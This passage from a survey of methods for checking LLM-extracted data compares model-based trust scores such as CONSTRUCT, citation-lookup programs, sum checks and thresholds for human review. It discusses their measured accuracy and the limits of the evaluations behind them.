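A cited sentence usually contains most of its own context, but an extracted field is only a name and a value, such as "temperature: 190", and its meaning depends on the record around it. To apply the "according to" test, a checker has to turn the field into a claim, such as "according to this paper, the run with this catalyst and this solvent took place at 190 °C". That claim can be false even if the value has the right format, looks plausible and appears in the paper, because 190 °C may be the temperature of a different run. A checker that only searches the document for the value will miss this error of association.

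Tools that extract data from scientific papers often attach a correct value to the wrong material, sample or experiment. *Optimizing Data Extraction from Materials Science Literature* (2025) describes an error called "wrong pairing", in which a tool finds the right materials and values but swaps the values between materials. *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value* (2026) describes tools that attribute a comparison material's value to the material under study, or mix measurements on thin films with measurements on bulk crystals. In *Agentic Literature Extraction Augments Targeted Protein Degradation Databases* (2026), which concerns compounds that make cells break down particular proteins, the model extracting the data took the time of greatest effect from one experiment and attached it to a measurement from another.

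*FormStruct-Bench* (Ban, Zhu and colleagues, 2027) measured the problem on images of filled-in forms. The best of 16 systems scored 83.85% for recovering the values, but no system put more than 17.91% of the values in exactly the right place in the form's hierarchy of sections and fields. The comparison exaggerates the gap, because the first score gives credit for near matches while the second requires the value and every level of its label to match exactly. The models also had to reconstruct the hierarchy, whereas most extraction tasks supply the list of fields in advance.

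Unlike a cited sentence, a field can also be empty. "Not reported" is a claim about the whole document, so no single passage can support it, and a checker has to look for the value that the generator marked as missing. *VERGE* (2026), a system that finds symptoms of colorectal cancer in clinical notes, does this. Before accepting that a note doesn't mention a symptom, its checker searches the note for every name the generator used for that symptom.

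A missing record is harder to notice. The generator in the protein study missed 29 records for one type of compound, and 24 of them came from a single paper with dense supplementary tables. A checker that receives the extracted records one at a time would find none of these omissions.

### How CONSTRUCT scores a record

Goh and Mueller, whose invoice example appeared earlier, call their method CONSTRUCT. Its checker is an ordinary language model that receives the same instructions, document and schema (the list of fields and their types) as the generator, along with the generator's output. It needs no labelled examples, so a company can use it on a new kind of document immediately.

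The most direct design would ask the checker about one field at a time, but a record with 50 fields would then need 50 calls, each including the whole document. One company told Goh and Mueller that it hit its provider's usage limits when it tried this on financial documents. A single call that scores all the fields costs much less but finds fewer of the errors. Goh and Mueller attribute this to the model dividing its processing among many fields, which makes it worse at connecting each value with the right instruction and the right parts of the schema and document. When they asked for just one score for the whole record, the model systematically overlooked errors in certain fields, but it caught them when it had to score every field.

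CONSTRUCT combines these approaches in five calls, which run in parallel:

- One call judges the whole record. The model first argues why the record might be wrong, then gives its confidence from 0 to 100 that the record is right.
- Two calls score every field. In one, the model gives each field a number from 0 to 100. In the other, it chooses from five ratings between "Certain" and "Likely Incorrect", which the program converts to 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 or 0.
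- Two calls ask for a list of the fields that seem wrong, followed by a rating of the whole record. The program gives each field on the list a score of 0.1 and every other field 0.9.

Each field thus gets four scores, and its trust score is their average. A field that passes every test gets (1 + 1 + 0.9 + 0.9) / 4 = 0.95, and one that fails every test gets 0.05. One document in the tests mentioned a "sex education seminar", and the generator entered "sex" as a person's sex. The word was in the document but had nothing to do with the field, and CONSTRUCT gave it 0.05. (The vendor on the invoice scored 0.99, which is above the maximum, so that example must come from another version of the software or from a run in which some calls timed out.)

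The trust score for the whole record is also an average, of five numbers. Three are the ratings that the model gave the record directly. The program calculates the other two from the two calls that score every field, using the harmonic mean. For *n* fields with scores *S*₁ to *S*ₙ, the harmonic mean is

*n* / (1/*S*₁ + 1/*S*₂ + … + 1/*S*ₙ)

The invoice's field scores of 0.99, 0.03, 0.16 and 0.98 have an ordinary average of 0.54, which could suggest a mediocre but usable record. Their harmonic mean is about 0.10, because the lowest scores dominate it. This suits the task, since one wrong field is enough to make a record wrong. However, a single low score has less effect in a long record. If one field scores 0.03 and all the others score 0.99, the harmonic mean is 0.11 with four fields and 0.60 with fifty, so users with long records need the field scores as well.

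### How well CONSTRUCT finds errors

Goh and Mueller tested CONSTRUCT on four datasets, which they wrote or corrected because they found too many mistakes in the public ones. Five models from OpenAI and Google extracted the data. The table shows the results for one of them, GPT-5.

| Dataset | What the generator extracts | Correct fields | Fully correct records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial entities | Companies, dates, amounts and four other categories | 94.9% | 70.0% |
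| Personal information | 56 categories, such as names and card numbers | 97.9% | 46.0% |
| Insurance claims | Four groups of details about each claim | 76.7% | 30.0% |
| Data tables | Row counts, column types and other statistics | 95.6% | 76.0% |

In the second dataset, GPT-5 got almost 98% of the fields right but made at least one mistake in more than half of the records. Even the best generator on each dataset made a mistake in at least 23% of the records. Having people handle only the least trustworthy 1 to 5% of cases, as Goh and Mueller suggest, would therefore leave many wrong records uncorrected in these datasets, although company documents may be easier.

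The checker in every test was GPT-4.1-mini, a small and cheap model. CONSTRUCT was better at ranking wrong records below correct ones than a single judging call or, where available, the probability that the generator had assigned to its own output. This held on all four datasets and for all five generators. CONSTRUCT also ranked individual fields better than either a single call for all fields or a separate call for each field. Removing any one of its five calls lowered its average AUROC by 3.2% to 5.7%, while adding more calls raised it by less than 1%.

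These results support the view that checking is easier than extracting, because a small model found errors made by much stronger ones. But the test was not independent, because Goh and Mueller work at Cleanlab, which sells this kind of scoring. The company's article, *Real-Time Error Detection for LLM Structured Outputs* (2025), uses the same benchmark to advertise the product and claims 25% greater precision and recall than the alternatives. The comparison also favours CONSTRUCT because the rival judges used a general prompt from 2023 that covers helpfulness, creativity and level of detail as well as accuracy, while CONSTRUCT's prompts describe the generator as untrustworthy and mostly tell the model to look for errors. Some of CONSTRUCT's advantage may therefore come from better instructions, and a single call with an equally strict prompt would have been a fairer comparison.

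A company with many labelled examples can train a small checker instead. In *PromptPort*, Kotte (2026) trained a model with 66 million parameters on about 249,000 examples of camera settings extracted from descriptions of photographs. The model estimates the probability that the value in each of six fields is right, and the program uses these estimates to choose among the answers of six generators. This gave an F1 of 0.890, compared with 0.745 for the best single generator. When the checker saw only the extracted values and not the description, F1 was 0.695, so nearly all of the benefit came from comparing the values with their source. The test covered only one narrow subject. Goh and Mueller also report that the companies they surveyed did not want to collect labels and train a checker.

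### A checker for chemistry experiments

CONSTRUCT doesn't ask the generator where it found each value. The pipeline that bin Javaid, Ben Hicham and colleagues (2026) describe in *Building and Auditing Chemical Datasets with LLMs* does, and its checker looks specifically for errors of association. The pipeline collects experiments on breaking down PET, the plastic used in drinks bottles, into reusable chemicals. One paper may report dozens of runs with the same catalyst and solvent that differ only in amounts, temperature or time, so a generator can easily combine values from two runs into a record that looks entirely normal. The pipeline has four steps:

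1. A program splits each paper into chunks of about ten sentences, preserves the rows and columns of tables, and gives every chunk a unique identifier. It leaves out figures.
2. The generator, GPT-5.6 Luna, writes a record for each experiment. The record has 12 fields, one of which lists the identifiers of the chunks that support it.
3. The checker, GPT-OSS-120B, receives the full paper and one record. It tests whether the paper supports each field and whether all the values belong to the same run. Before it gives a verdict, it has to write a short critique that cites chunks by their identifiers.
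4. If the checker rejects a field, it proposes a new value and cites the text that supports it. The team publishes these corrections next to the original records and does not apply them automatically.

Requiring citations may also have improved the extraction itself. The team compared the generator's records with 295 experiments collected by hand from 24 papers. F1 was 0.716 without required citations and 0.780 with them. The team ran each version only three times, and the results varied between runs. If citing had no effect, a difference this large would arise by chance about 8% of the time (*p* = 0.079), so the improvement is likely but not established.

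The team then ran the checker on all 3,942 records from 561 papers. It accepted 67.5% of them, proposed corrections for 30.5%, and rejected 2.0%. The most common corrections were to the mass of the catalyst (508) and of the solvent (327). Authors often give these masses only in the methods section and list ratios in the results table, so a generator that reads the table without the methods section gets the ratios right but the masses wrong. Simple rules catch few such errors. One such rule is that a reaction's yield can't exceed the share of plastic converted, and only 28 of 1,423 records broke it.

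The checker accepted 67.5% of records, but the share that were correct may be quite different. When people reviewed 120 of the checker's proposed corrections, 59 fixed a real error, 57 replaced one acceptable entry with another, such as a synonym for a chemical, and 4 were wrong. If the other corrections are similar, many of the rejected records had no errors. The checker also can't detect experiments that the generator missed.

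### What the sample of 112 records measures

To test the checker, bin Javaid and colleagues compared its verdicts with those of human reviewers on 112 records. The checker and the humans agreed on 96 (85.7%), but this figure depends heavily on how the team chose the sample. They had also run a second automatic grader, which compares each record with the experiments collected by hand. Of the 296 records that the generator had extracted from the benchmark papers, the team reviewed all those on which the checker and this grader disagreed, all those that both flagged, and a random selection of those that both accepted.

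| Verdicts of the checker and the second grader | Records | Reviewed by people | Checker right |
|---|---|---|---|
| They disagreed | 51 | 51 | 43 |
| Both flagged the record | 12 | 12 | 4 |
| Both accepted the record | 233 | 49 | 49 |
| Total | 296 | 112 | 96 |

Disputed records make up 46% of the sample but only 17% of the benchmark, so the sample makes the checker look worse than it would on ordinary records. If the checker was also right about the other 184 records that both had accepted, it was right about 280 of 296, or 95%.

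But this higher figure is plain accuracy, which is a poor measure of how useful the flags are. The team doesn't discuss the 12 records that both methods flagged, but subtraction shows that people agreed with the checker on only 4 and that the other 8 were false alarms.

The checker's acceptances look more reliable. All 49 records accepted by both the checker and the second grader were correct, which makes an error rate above about 6% in that group unlikely. However, the full dataset has no second grader, and acceptance by the checker alone is weaker evidence. The benchmark also covers only one of the three chemical processes in the dataset.

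The checker beat the second grader in 43 of the 51 disputed cases, but this is less impressive than it seems, because in 34 of the 51 the second grader automatically rejected the record for matching none of the experiments collected by hand. The checker could read the paper and see that many of these experiments were real.

Despite these limits, the sample is informative because it includes records that the checker had flagged. By contrast, in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a study of AI-written clinical notes, a clinician reviewed ten extracted facts after an automatic audit had removed those it considered unsupported. The clinician found that the cited quotation supported every one. This sample could show that the generator was fairly accurate, but not whether the audit caught the generator's errors.

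### Answers from databases

Some values come from a database rather than a document. A model translates a question into a query in SQL, the standard language for databases, and the database returns a result. The source of a statement such as "26 patients had the disease" is then the query and its result. A checker has to confirm that the query returned 26, which a program can do by rerunning the query, and decide whether the query correctly expresses the original question.

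The second test is necessary because a wrong query often runs without any error. *SQLens* (2025) gives an example of a query that returns 0 when the right answer is 26. A report that copied the 0 would match its source. A correct value doesn't prove that the query is right either. *SpotIt* (2025) describes a question about the number of male patients who met certain conditions, where the model's query counted duplicate entries. The query would return the correct number on a database where no patient appears twice, but would fail once a second examination was added for one of the patients.

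*What Predicts Correctness in Text-to-SQL?* (Richardson, 2026) compares ways to predict whether a query is right. GPT-4o-mini wrote queries for 800 questions about eight databases, and 45.1% of the queries returned the same result as one written by a person. The table shows how well each signal separated the right queries from the wrong ones.

| Signal | AUROC |
|---|---|
| The query runs and returns rows | 0.500 (chance) |
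| The generator writes the same query repeatedly | 0.675 |
| GPT-4o-mini judges the query | 0.724 |
| GPT-4o judges the query | 0.770 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 judges the query | 0.776 |
| GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6 combined | 0.822 |

Model checkers were clearly the best option, but they did not make the answers safe. With the two strongest checkers combined and a fairly strict cut-off, the system answered 27% of the questions and got 24% of those wrong. Asking the generator to review its own work was worse. Its revisions raised the share of correct queries to only 46.8%, and it then reported at least 90% confidence in 99% of the revised queries.

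A checker also needs to be strong relative to the generator. GPT-4o-mini's AUROC as a checker fell from 0.724 to 0.677 when GPT-4.1-mini, a better generator, wrote the queries. CONSTRUCT's success with a small checker should therefore be interpreted cautiously. Comparing a value with a document may remain easy for a weak model even when the generator is strong, but judging a query requires the same reasoning as writing one.

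Training a checker on labelled queries helped only with databases it had seen in training. Richardson's trained checkers reached an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.80 on those databases but about 0.66 on new ones, where GPT-4o scored 0.71 without such training. *TraceSQL* (2026), a trained checker that uses 67 features of the question, the database and the query, reached 0.64 on new databases.

The model checkers in Richardson's study read the question and the query but not the result. Seeing the result might have helped them, since a result of 0 patients could look suspicious. Telling GPT-4o-mini how the database was organised made almost no difference to its score as a checker, so it may not have been testing whether the query used the right columns. *PV-SQL* (2026) partly addresses this problem with rules that extract the conditions from a question and test whether each appears in the query.

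### Clinical records and systematic reviews

Some of the largest human tests of extracted fields come from medicine. In *Configurable Clinical Information Extraction with Agentic RAG* (2026), a system filled in 74 fields for each of 99 lymphoma patients and gave the passages that supported each value. Physicians compared all 7,326 values with the hospital's own systems and rejected 253 (3.5%). None of the rejected values contained invented content. In nine cases the system missed a value that was in the records, and in one it filled in a field that should have been empty. Most errors therefore came from misreading or misusing real information, which a check for invented text would not detect.

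The physicians did all the checking in that study. Researchers who write systematic reviews, which combine the results of many papers, have tried to reduce this work by having several models extract the same fields and comparing the answers. This check is simple because no model has to judge another's work. Vivekanantha, Kahlon and colleagues (2026), in *Automated data extraction for systematic reviews*, gave GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro eight papers on young patients who had a second operation on a knee ligament. Both models were fully correct on 315 of 384 fields (82%), both were only partly correct on 28, and both were wrong on 15. The paper also reports that at least one model was fully correct on 95.1% of the fields, but its own counts add up to 339 fields, or 88.3%. Many of the fields ask the same question about the first and the second operation, which makes errors of association more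 likely. Both models were fully correct on about 82% of the fields about the first operation, but only 69% of those about the second.

*How Often Do Large Language Models Agree with Each Other* (Sanlier, Sulaimanov and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test, in which four models extracted 22 fields from each of 91 papers on AI for brain imaging. All four models gave the same answer for 910 of 1,994 items. That answer matched the experts' wording in 85.8% of those cases and their meaning in 95.3%. Agreement was a much better sign of accuracy for simple fields than for difficult ones. When all four models agreed, they matched the experts' wording on 96.6% of the simplest items, 73.2% of medium-difficulty items and 38.1% of the hardest. The last figure is based on only 21 items, and requiring exact wording lowers all three, but agreement can't replace a check against the paper when a field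 requires interpretation.

*EviSearch* (2026), which extracts data from reports of clinical trials, combines two generators with a checker. Each value comes with a page number and a quotation, and the checker reads the cited passage in the source independently to see whether it arrives at the same value. The values matched for 98.9% of those the system accepted, and the system's overall accuracy was 91.7%. The developers also tried a stricter version that removed any value the checker could not reproduce, but 53% of the values removed for this reason were correct. The checker's failure to find a value doesn't show whether the value is missing from the document or was overlooked, so the developers kept such values and marked them for review.

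## The case for checking with code and built-in source links

A program that searches a document for exact text returns the same result every time, whereas a model may overlook a value on one run and find it on the next. If the program's result is wrong, a developer can find the line of code responsible and correct it. Some developers therefore want to use a second model only for questions that a program can't settle. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026) write in *AutoPyVerifier* that model checkers are flexible but inconsistent, and can mistake a plausible output for a correct one. They describe programs as reliable and easy to inspect, but note that each tests only a narrow property and that somebody has to write new ones for each task.

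### Looking up references

The most basic check is whether a cited work exists. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) summarizes an audit in *The Lancet* that found a fabricated reference in one in 277 biomedical papers from early 2026, up from one in 2,828 in 2023. Peer reviewers are unlikely to catch these references. *GhostCite* (2026) surveyed 97 researchers and found that 76.7% of the reviewers among them do not check references thoroughly.

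A lookup program splits a reference into its parts and searches databases such as Crossref, OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar for the closest record. Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026), in *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, score the match with a fixed formula:

*s* = 0.60*t* + 0.20*a* + 0.15*y* + 0.05*v*

Here *t*, *a*, *y* and *v* measure from 0 to 1 how well the title, authors, year and venue agree. The program labels a reference as existing if *s* is at least 0.85, as fabricated if *s* is below 0.60, and as unresolved in between. A reference with the title, year and venue of a real paper but entirely invented authors would score 0.80, so the program would leave it unresolved.

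The team ran the program on 17,443 references that four models had written from memory, and checked 100 of its labels by hand. The program was right about 31 of the 32 references it labelled as existing and 29 of the 33 it labelled as fabricated. Of the 35 it left unresolved, 16 were fabrications and 4 were real. Its definite labels were thus fairly reliable, but it left 36% to 61% of references unresolved, depending on which model wrote them and under what instructions. The program may also give too much weight to titles. *Hallucination Detector* (Romero and Choudhary, 2026) found that the most common sign of a fabricated reference is authors who match no real publication, while a matching title is only weak evidence that a reference is genuine.

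Web links need a different test, because a dead link may once have worked. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) look for an old copy of the page in the Wayback Machine, a web archive. If there is none, the AI system probably invented the address. By this test, 3% to 13% of the links from ten models and research agents had never existed. They then let three models use an 83-line program to test and replace their own links. The share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, and to under 1% for the other two. The program could not classify 10% to 20% of links, often because websites block automated visits, but most of these pages opened in an ordinary browser.

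Free Law Project (2024) offers a service that finds citations to court cases in a text and looks them up in a database, which now holds about 18 million citations. A reviewer for LawNext's *LawDroid Launches CiteCheck AI, a Fail-Safe Against AI Citation Hallucinations* (2025) tried a tool that uses this database. It flagged the citations he had made up, but also several real ones, some of which had only a number from the commercial database Westlaw and others of which abbreviated the parties' names. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* explains that many American opinions are available only behind paywalls, whereas a free database covers most Canadian ones. A "not found" result is therefore stronger evidence of fabrication in Canada than in the United States.

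### A program that accused real papers

A program repeats its errors as consistently as its correct results, so one mistake in the code can produce hundreds of false alarms. In January 2026, a researcher reported that 17.0% of the citations in 50 survey papers on language models did not lead to a real work. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026) withdrew that figure in November and gave a corrected rate of 0.14%.

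The original program read the references from PDF files, where a missing space can join an identifier to the text after it. The program looked up the combined string, found nothing, and reported the identifier as false. Of the 939 citations it flagged, the new audit matched 652 to real works and confirmed none as fabrications. Another 208 corresponded to no reference and were probably fragments of tables or captions. The program also extracted nothing from 16 of the 50 papers, and those 16 contained 9 of the 13 fabrications that the new audit found.

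The new audit read the references from the papers' source files, but its program still identified fabrications poorly. It marked 49 references as missing from the databases or as carrying another work's identifier, and only 5 of these were fabrications. İlter found the other 8 fabrications by reviewing 277 partial matches with help from an AI assistant. The program wrongly flagged only about 0.5% of the references that were not fabricated, but fabrications were so rare that nine out of ten flags were wrong. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) reports a similar result for computing education papers, where manual checks confirmed 30 fabrications among 464 candidates.

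Nine of İlter's 13 fabricated citations combined parts of real publications into one that doesn't exist. One gave the correct identifier for a paper on a method called Self-Refine, but with invented authors and a longer title. A program that checked only the identifier would have accepted it.

This episode supports the claim that developers can list a program's failures, since İlter traced most of the false flags to specific errors in the code. But that happened only after a reader questioned the figures, ten months after publication. İlter recommends that lookup programs report "not found" separately from "not checked", so that a failed database query does not count as evidence of fabrication.

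Badalova and Mayr tested five available tools on 104 references from three documents. They had checked the references by hand and found problems in 33, including wrong details and fabrications.

| Tool | Problem references flagged | Valid references wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 of 33 (97%) | 36 of 71 (51%) |
| CheckIfExist | 31 of 33 (94%) | 34 of 71 (48%) |
| Hallucinator | 29 of 33 (88%) | 28 of 71 (39%) |
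| HalRef | 24 of 33 (73%) | 53 of 71 (75%) |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 of 33 (55%) | 20 of 71 (28%) |

HalRef, designed for one family of conference papers, flagged valid references as often as problematic ones. Badalova and Mayr attribute the tools' errors largely to mistakes in reading references from PDFs and to gaps in the databases.

### Matching quotations and checking form

A program can also check whether a quotation appears in the cited source. GopherCite prevented false quotations by restricting what the model could write, but a program can catch them afterwards. In *Attributable by Construction* (Guan, 2026), a model copies a quotation from a news article and a program finds its position, because models often miscount positions. The program first looks for an exact match. If there is none, it ignores case, spacing and punctuation and accepts the closest passage if it is similar enough.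 It found 88% of quotations exactly and another 9% with this looser match, and it discarded the remaining 3%. For about 4% of quotations, it picked the wrong occurrence of a repeated phrase.

The same idea works for extracted data. Piccioli, Santin and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgments to Issues*, used a model to extract the legal issues from about 330,000 Italian tax judgments, along with the laws and cases each issue depends on. A program converts every legal reference in the judgment and in the model's output to a standard identifier, so that different ways of citing the same law still match. It then deletes any reference that is not in the judgment. This removes invented laws, but it would not detect a law that is in the judgment but that the model attached to the wrong issue.

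Schema checks test whether a record has the right fields and whether each value is allowed. In the Italian records, for example, the party that an issue favours must be the taxpayer, the tax authority or "other". These checks catch missing fields and impossible dates, but a record can pass them and still be wrong. In Guan's system, 99% of the model's outputs fitted the schema, but only 90% of the extracted claims followed from their own quotations.

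### Adding up the columns

Government accounts allow a stronger check because they print totals at several levels. Aggarwal, Kulkarni and colleagues (2025), in *Information Extraction From Fiscal Documents Using LLMs*, had Gemini 2.5 Pro copy more than 1,000 pages of fiscal documents from the Indian state of Karnataka into tables. A program then tested whether the items added up to the printed totals. Suppose a page gives these figures for one office:

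| | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Salaries | 40 | 44 |
| Travel | 12 | 13 |
| Supplies | 8 | 9 |
| Printed total | 60 | 66 |

If the generator copies the travel costs for 2019 as 17, the items add up to 65 and the check fails. The figures for 2020 still add up, so a reviewer has to look at only the three items and the total for 2019. If another table in the document also gives the office's total as 60, the total is probably right and one of the three items is wrong.

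But if the generator swaps the costs of travel and supplies for 2019, the sum is still 60 and the check passes. A sum check therefore misses some errors of association. It can also reject a perfect copy if the printed total is wrong.

The program made 2,311 comparisons, of which 1,952 (84%) passed. Items added up to their totals in 80% of cases, and totals from two tables matched in 96%. For each failure, the program reported the page, the heading and the years that did not match. Aggarwal and colleagues had no correct copy of the data, so they could not measure what share of the numbers was right. The pass rate is only a rough guide, because one wrong number can make a whole comparison fail, and errors that cancel out go undetected.

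### Summaries that carry their sources

The checks so far test an output after the generator has finished it. Guan's system, CAMS, instead keeps a link to the source from the start. To summarize several news articles on the same event, it first extracts short claims, each with a quotation that the program has located in the article. It then merges claims with the same meaning. In one example, three articles report that American regulators put a drug recall in the most serious category, Class I. The system merges these reports into one claim with an identifier that links to all three passages. A model writes the summary from a selection of such claims and must end every sentence with the identifiers of the claims it used. The program deletes any sentence without a valid identifier.

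This guarantees that every sentence in the summary leads to a real passage, no matter how badly the models perform, but not that the passage supports the sentence. CAMS tests for support with an entailment model. It checks the whole sentence against the cited passages, then checks each of its atomic facts to catch unsupported additions. If a sentence fails either test, the system tries to repair it up to twice and deletes it if it still fails.

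Three annotators judged 255 claims from each of three systems. They found that the cited text fully supported 89% of the claims from CAMS, 82% from *Attribute First, then Generate*, which also cites short spans, and 68% from a model that cited whole passages. Checking a claim took them 9 seconds with CAMS, 14 with *Attribute First, then Generate* and 31 with whole passages, so most of the time saved came from citing shorter text. CAMS costs about eight times as much as a single call to a model and takes 65 seconds longer per summary, so it saves time overall only if somebody checks at least three claims.

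Guan also tested a version that added citations after writing the summary. Its citations were only slightly less accurate (79% correct, compared with 84%), but 11% of its sentences had no citation. Keeping track of sources during writing therefore mainly ensures that every sentence has a link. Accuracy still depends partly on the entailment model, since removing its final tests lowered the share of correct citations to 77%.

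A citation interface can pass such links to other software as a document number and the start and end character positions of the cited passage. That software can then extract and display the passage without relying on a model to copy it. Guan published about 320,000 claims in this form without the quotations, because a script can restore them from the user's own copy of the articles. The positions are reliable only if both copies of the text are identical, so an edited article or a different conversion from PDF would break the links.

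### Programs that a model writes

Writing checks by hand takes time, so Pezeshkpour and Hruschka have a model write them. The developer supplies a set of outputs with labels for right and wrong. A model proposes several sets of short Python functions, each of which tests one property, and AutoPyVerifier measures how well each set predicts the labels. It then chooses a set to improve, gives a model examples that this set misjudged, and asks for up to three revised versions. It repeats this 20 times. The score that decides which set to revise next is

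F1 + *α* × exploration − *β* × number of functions + *γ* × feasibility

The exploration term favours sets that the system has rarely revised. Feasibility is 1 if a set correctly judges more than half of the right outputs and more than half of the wrong ones, and 0 otherwise, so a set that accepts everything has a feasibility of 0. The developer chooses the weights *α*, *β* and *γ*. The final sets contained only one to six functions.

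The tests covered mathematics, programming, calls to software functions and following instructions, but not citations or extracted records. Five models wrote checks for answers by GPT-4.1. Gemini 3.1 Pro's checks on function calls reached the highest F1, 96.4, up from 55.6 before the search. This figure is probably too high, because the system appears to have chosen the checks using the same answers. The same checks scored 74.3 on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's answers to the same questions. For these new answers, the search improved the checks in 16 of the 20 combinations of model and task, made no difference in 3 and made them worse in 1. The final F1 on the new answers ranged from 37 to 92.

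Letting the generator, GPT-4.1, run the checks on its drafts also raised its accuracy by 1.6 to 17 percentage points, with the largest gain in following instructions. The functions always give the same verdict on the same values, but a model first has to extract those values, such as the final answer or the numbers in a text, and it can make mistakes.

### What code leaves to a model

Most sentences in a report paraphrase their sources or draw conclusions from them, and code can't check such sentences in general. A program that searched the paragraph on George Harrison for the number 25 would wrongly reject the claim about his age. A program that subtracted dates would handle that claim but few others. Free text in extracted records has the same problem. The Italian records contain a summary and an account of the judge's reasoning, and the program that removes invented laws doesn't test whether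 they are accurate.

Supporters of checking with code reply that it leaves less for a model to judge. CAMS gives the reader about 22 tokens (words or parts of words) of source text per claim, compared with 95 for the system that cites passages. İlter's program confirmed 93% of 9,281 references and left 326 for a closer look. But Zhao and colleagues' program left around half of the references it checked unresolved, because models had written them from memory and many were wrong. Code therefore saves less work when the output contains many errors, which is when a user most needs a checker.

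Several systems use a model only for the cases that a lookup can't settle. In *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026) checked 108,000 references from nine models against OpenAlex, then used GPT-5.4 mini with web search to check those that OpenAlex did not fully confirm. Two experts agreed with 93% of a sample of 200 labels. No model got more than 10.5% of its references right in every detail, so the sample probably contained few correct references and is weak evidence of how often the method flags correct references as wrong.

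*CITECHECK* (Khajavi, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) uses a model for every reference, but only to compare it with the record that a program has found. The model scores the match from 0 to 10. The system labels a reference correct if it scores at least 7.25 and fabricated if it scores below 1.25. Anything in between is labelled a real work with some wrong details. On 792 physics references, the system chose the right label for 88.9%. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the model that did the comparing, labelled 70.1% correctly from memory and 81.6% with web search, so more than half of the improvement came from access to outside evidence.

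The system scored an F1 of 98.3 on fabricated references but only 81.7 on those with altered details. The fabricated ones may have been unusually easy, because a model had invented them for the test and changed the title, authors and other details together. References like İlter's, which mix real and invented parts, are closer to the altered ones, on which the system did worse. Khajavi and colleagues also started from references in a uniform text format, most of them to papers in a single archive. In Badalova and Mayr's test, RefChecker flagged half of the valid references even though it also used a model for suspicious cases. Russinovich (2026) reports in *Phantom References* that running RefChecker cost about 4 cents per paper in one large scan, but the labor of checking every false alarm will cost far more.

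## The case for using checkers only to direct human review

Checkers, whether they are models or ordinary programs, sometimes flag correct items and pass incorrect ones. Supporters of human review would therefore let a checker choose what people read first, but never let it certify that an item is correct. Ranking is useful as long as errors are more common among low-scoring items than high-scoring ones, while certification requires the checker to be right about every item that nobody will read again.

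*Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) applies this idea to two datasets that pair English sentences with logical formulas. People review the items a model rejected first and those it accepted last, so accuracy rises fastest at the start of the queue. If the program can't read the model's output, the item goes to a person immediately, because unreadable output doesn't show whether the item is right. Only 131 of 243 such items (54%) were right.

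### From a trust score to a decision

People review the items whose trust score falls below a threshold, and the rest go through unread. If *p* is the share of items that are wrong, *r* is the checker's recall and *f* is its false positive rate, then

share sent to review = *pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*

error rate among accepted items = *p*(1 − *r*) / (1 − share sent to review)

In the earlier example, people review 12.5% of the 1,000 sentences, and 2.3% of the accepted ones are wrong. A higher threshold sends more sentences to review and usually leaves fewer errors.

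The right threshold for review depends on how much work a missed error causes. Suppose that reviewing a sentence takes 2 minutes, whether or not it contains an error, and that a missed error causes 30 minutes of work later. Review then saves time if the chance of an error is above 2/30, or 6.7%. People should read the flagged sentences, 24% of which are wrong, and skip the accepted ones. But if a missed error causes ten hours of work, review saves time above 0.33%, so people should read the accepted sentences too. The checker then doesn't reduce how much they read, and is only useful for deciding where to start.

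Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, adds that people can also choose how long to look. In his model, the chance of finding an error within *V* minutes is 1 − e^(−*V*/*κ*), where *κ* is the average time it takes to find an error that is there. If a missed error wastes *c* minutes and a found one takes *R* minutes to repair, checking saves time on average only when the chance of an error is above *κ* / (*c* − *R*). With *κ* = 5, *R* = 10 and *c* = 600, this is 0.85%. The best checking time is then about 12 minutes for a draft with a 10% chance of an error, and less than a minute for one with a 1% chance. As long as the generator's error rate is above 0.85%, someone who follows this rule lets errors through at a rate of 0.85%, so a better generator saves time but doesn't reduce the errors that remain.

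Reviewers also miss errors in the material they check. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of AI flags in the American food assistance programme, assumes that staff correct 80% of the real errors they review, but the figure may be much lower in other settings. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* cites a study in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught only a quarter to a third of planted errors. In the example, the checker flags 30 of the 50 unsupported sentences. If reviewers correct 80% of those 30, 26 errors remain in the report; if they correct a third, 40 remain. Describing the error in the flag should help, but some errors are never flagged. In the benefits simulation, for instance, no checker can detect income from a job that the applicant didn't mention, because it leaves no trace in the documents.

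### Whether people need to handle only 1 to 5% of cases

Goh and Mueller claim that people need to handle only 1 to 5% of cases, but they give no data for this, and it doesn't hold in their own tests if a case is a whole record. Even with a perfect checker and the best generator on each of their four datasets, people who reviewed 5% of all records would leave errors in 19% to 58% of the rest.

The claim is more plausible if "case" means a single field. In the dataset of personal information, a perfect checker could direct reviewers to all of GPT-5's wrong fields within the 5%, but reviewers would still have to open more than half of the documents.

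The claim holds only if errors are already rare and the checker finds most of them without many false alarms. Suppose 2% of items are wrong, people can review 5% of items, and the company tolerates errors in 0.5% of the items that nobody reviews. The checker then needs a recall of at least 76% and a false positive rate of at most about 3.5%. At a false positive rate of 5%, false alarms alone would take up almost all of the reviewers' time.

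A checker for AI-generated video came close to these conditions. In *Verify What Matters* (2026), three people independently reviewed 1,177 of its checks on whether a video met its requirements. The checker had flagged 31 of them (2.6%). On average, the reviewers confirmed 92% of the flags and 99.7% of the acceptances, and the checker had caught about 90% of the violations they found. But these figures imply that fewer than 3% of the checks involved a violation, and a company can't assume that its own documents contain so few errors.

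### Measuring what slips through

The checker's scores alone can't show how many errors it misses, so people have to read some of the items it accepted. If they read a random sample of *k* accepted items and find no errors, they can say with 95% confidence that the error rate among accepted items is at most

1 − 0.05^(1/*k*)

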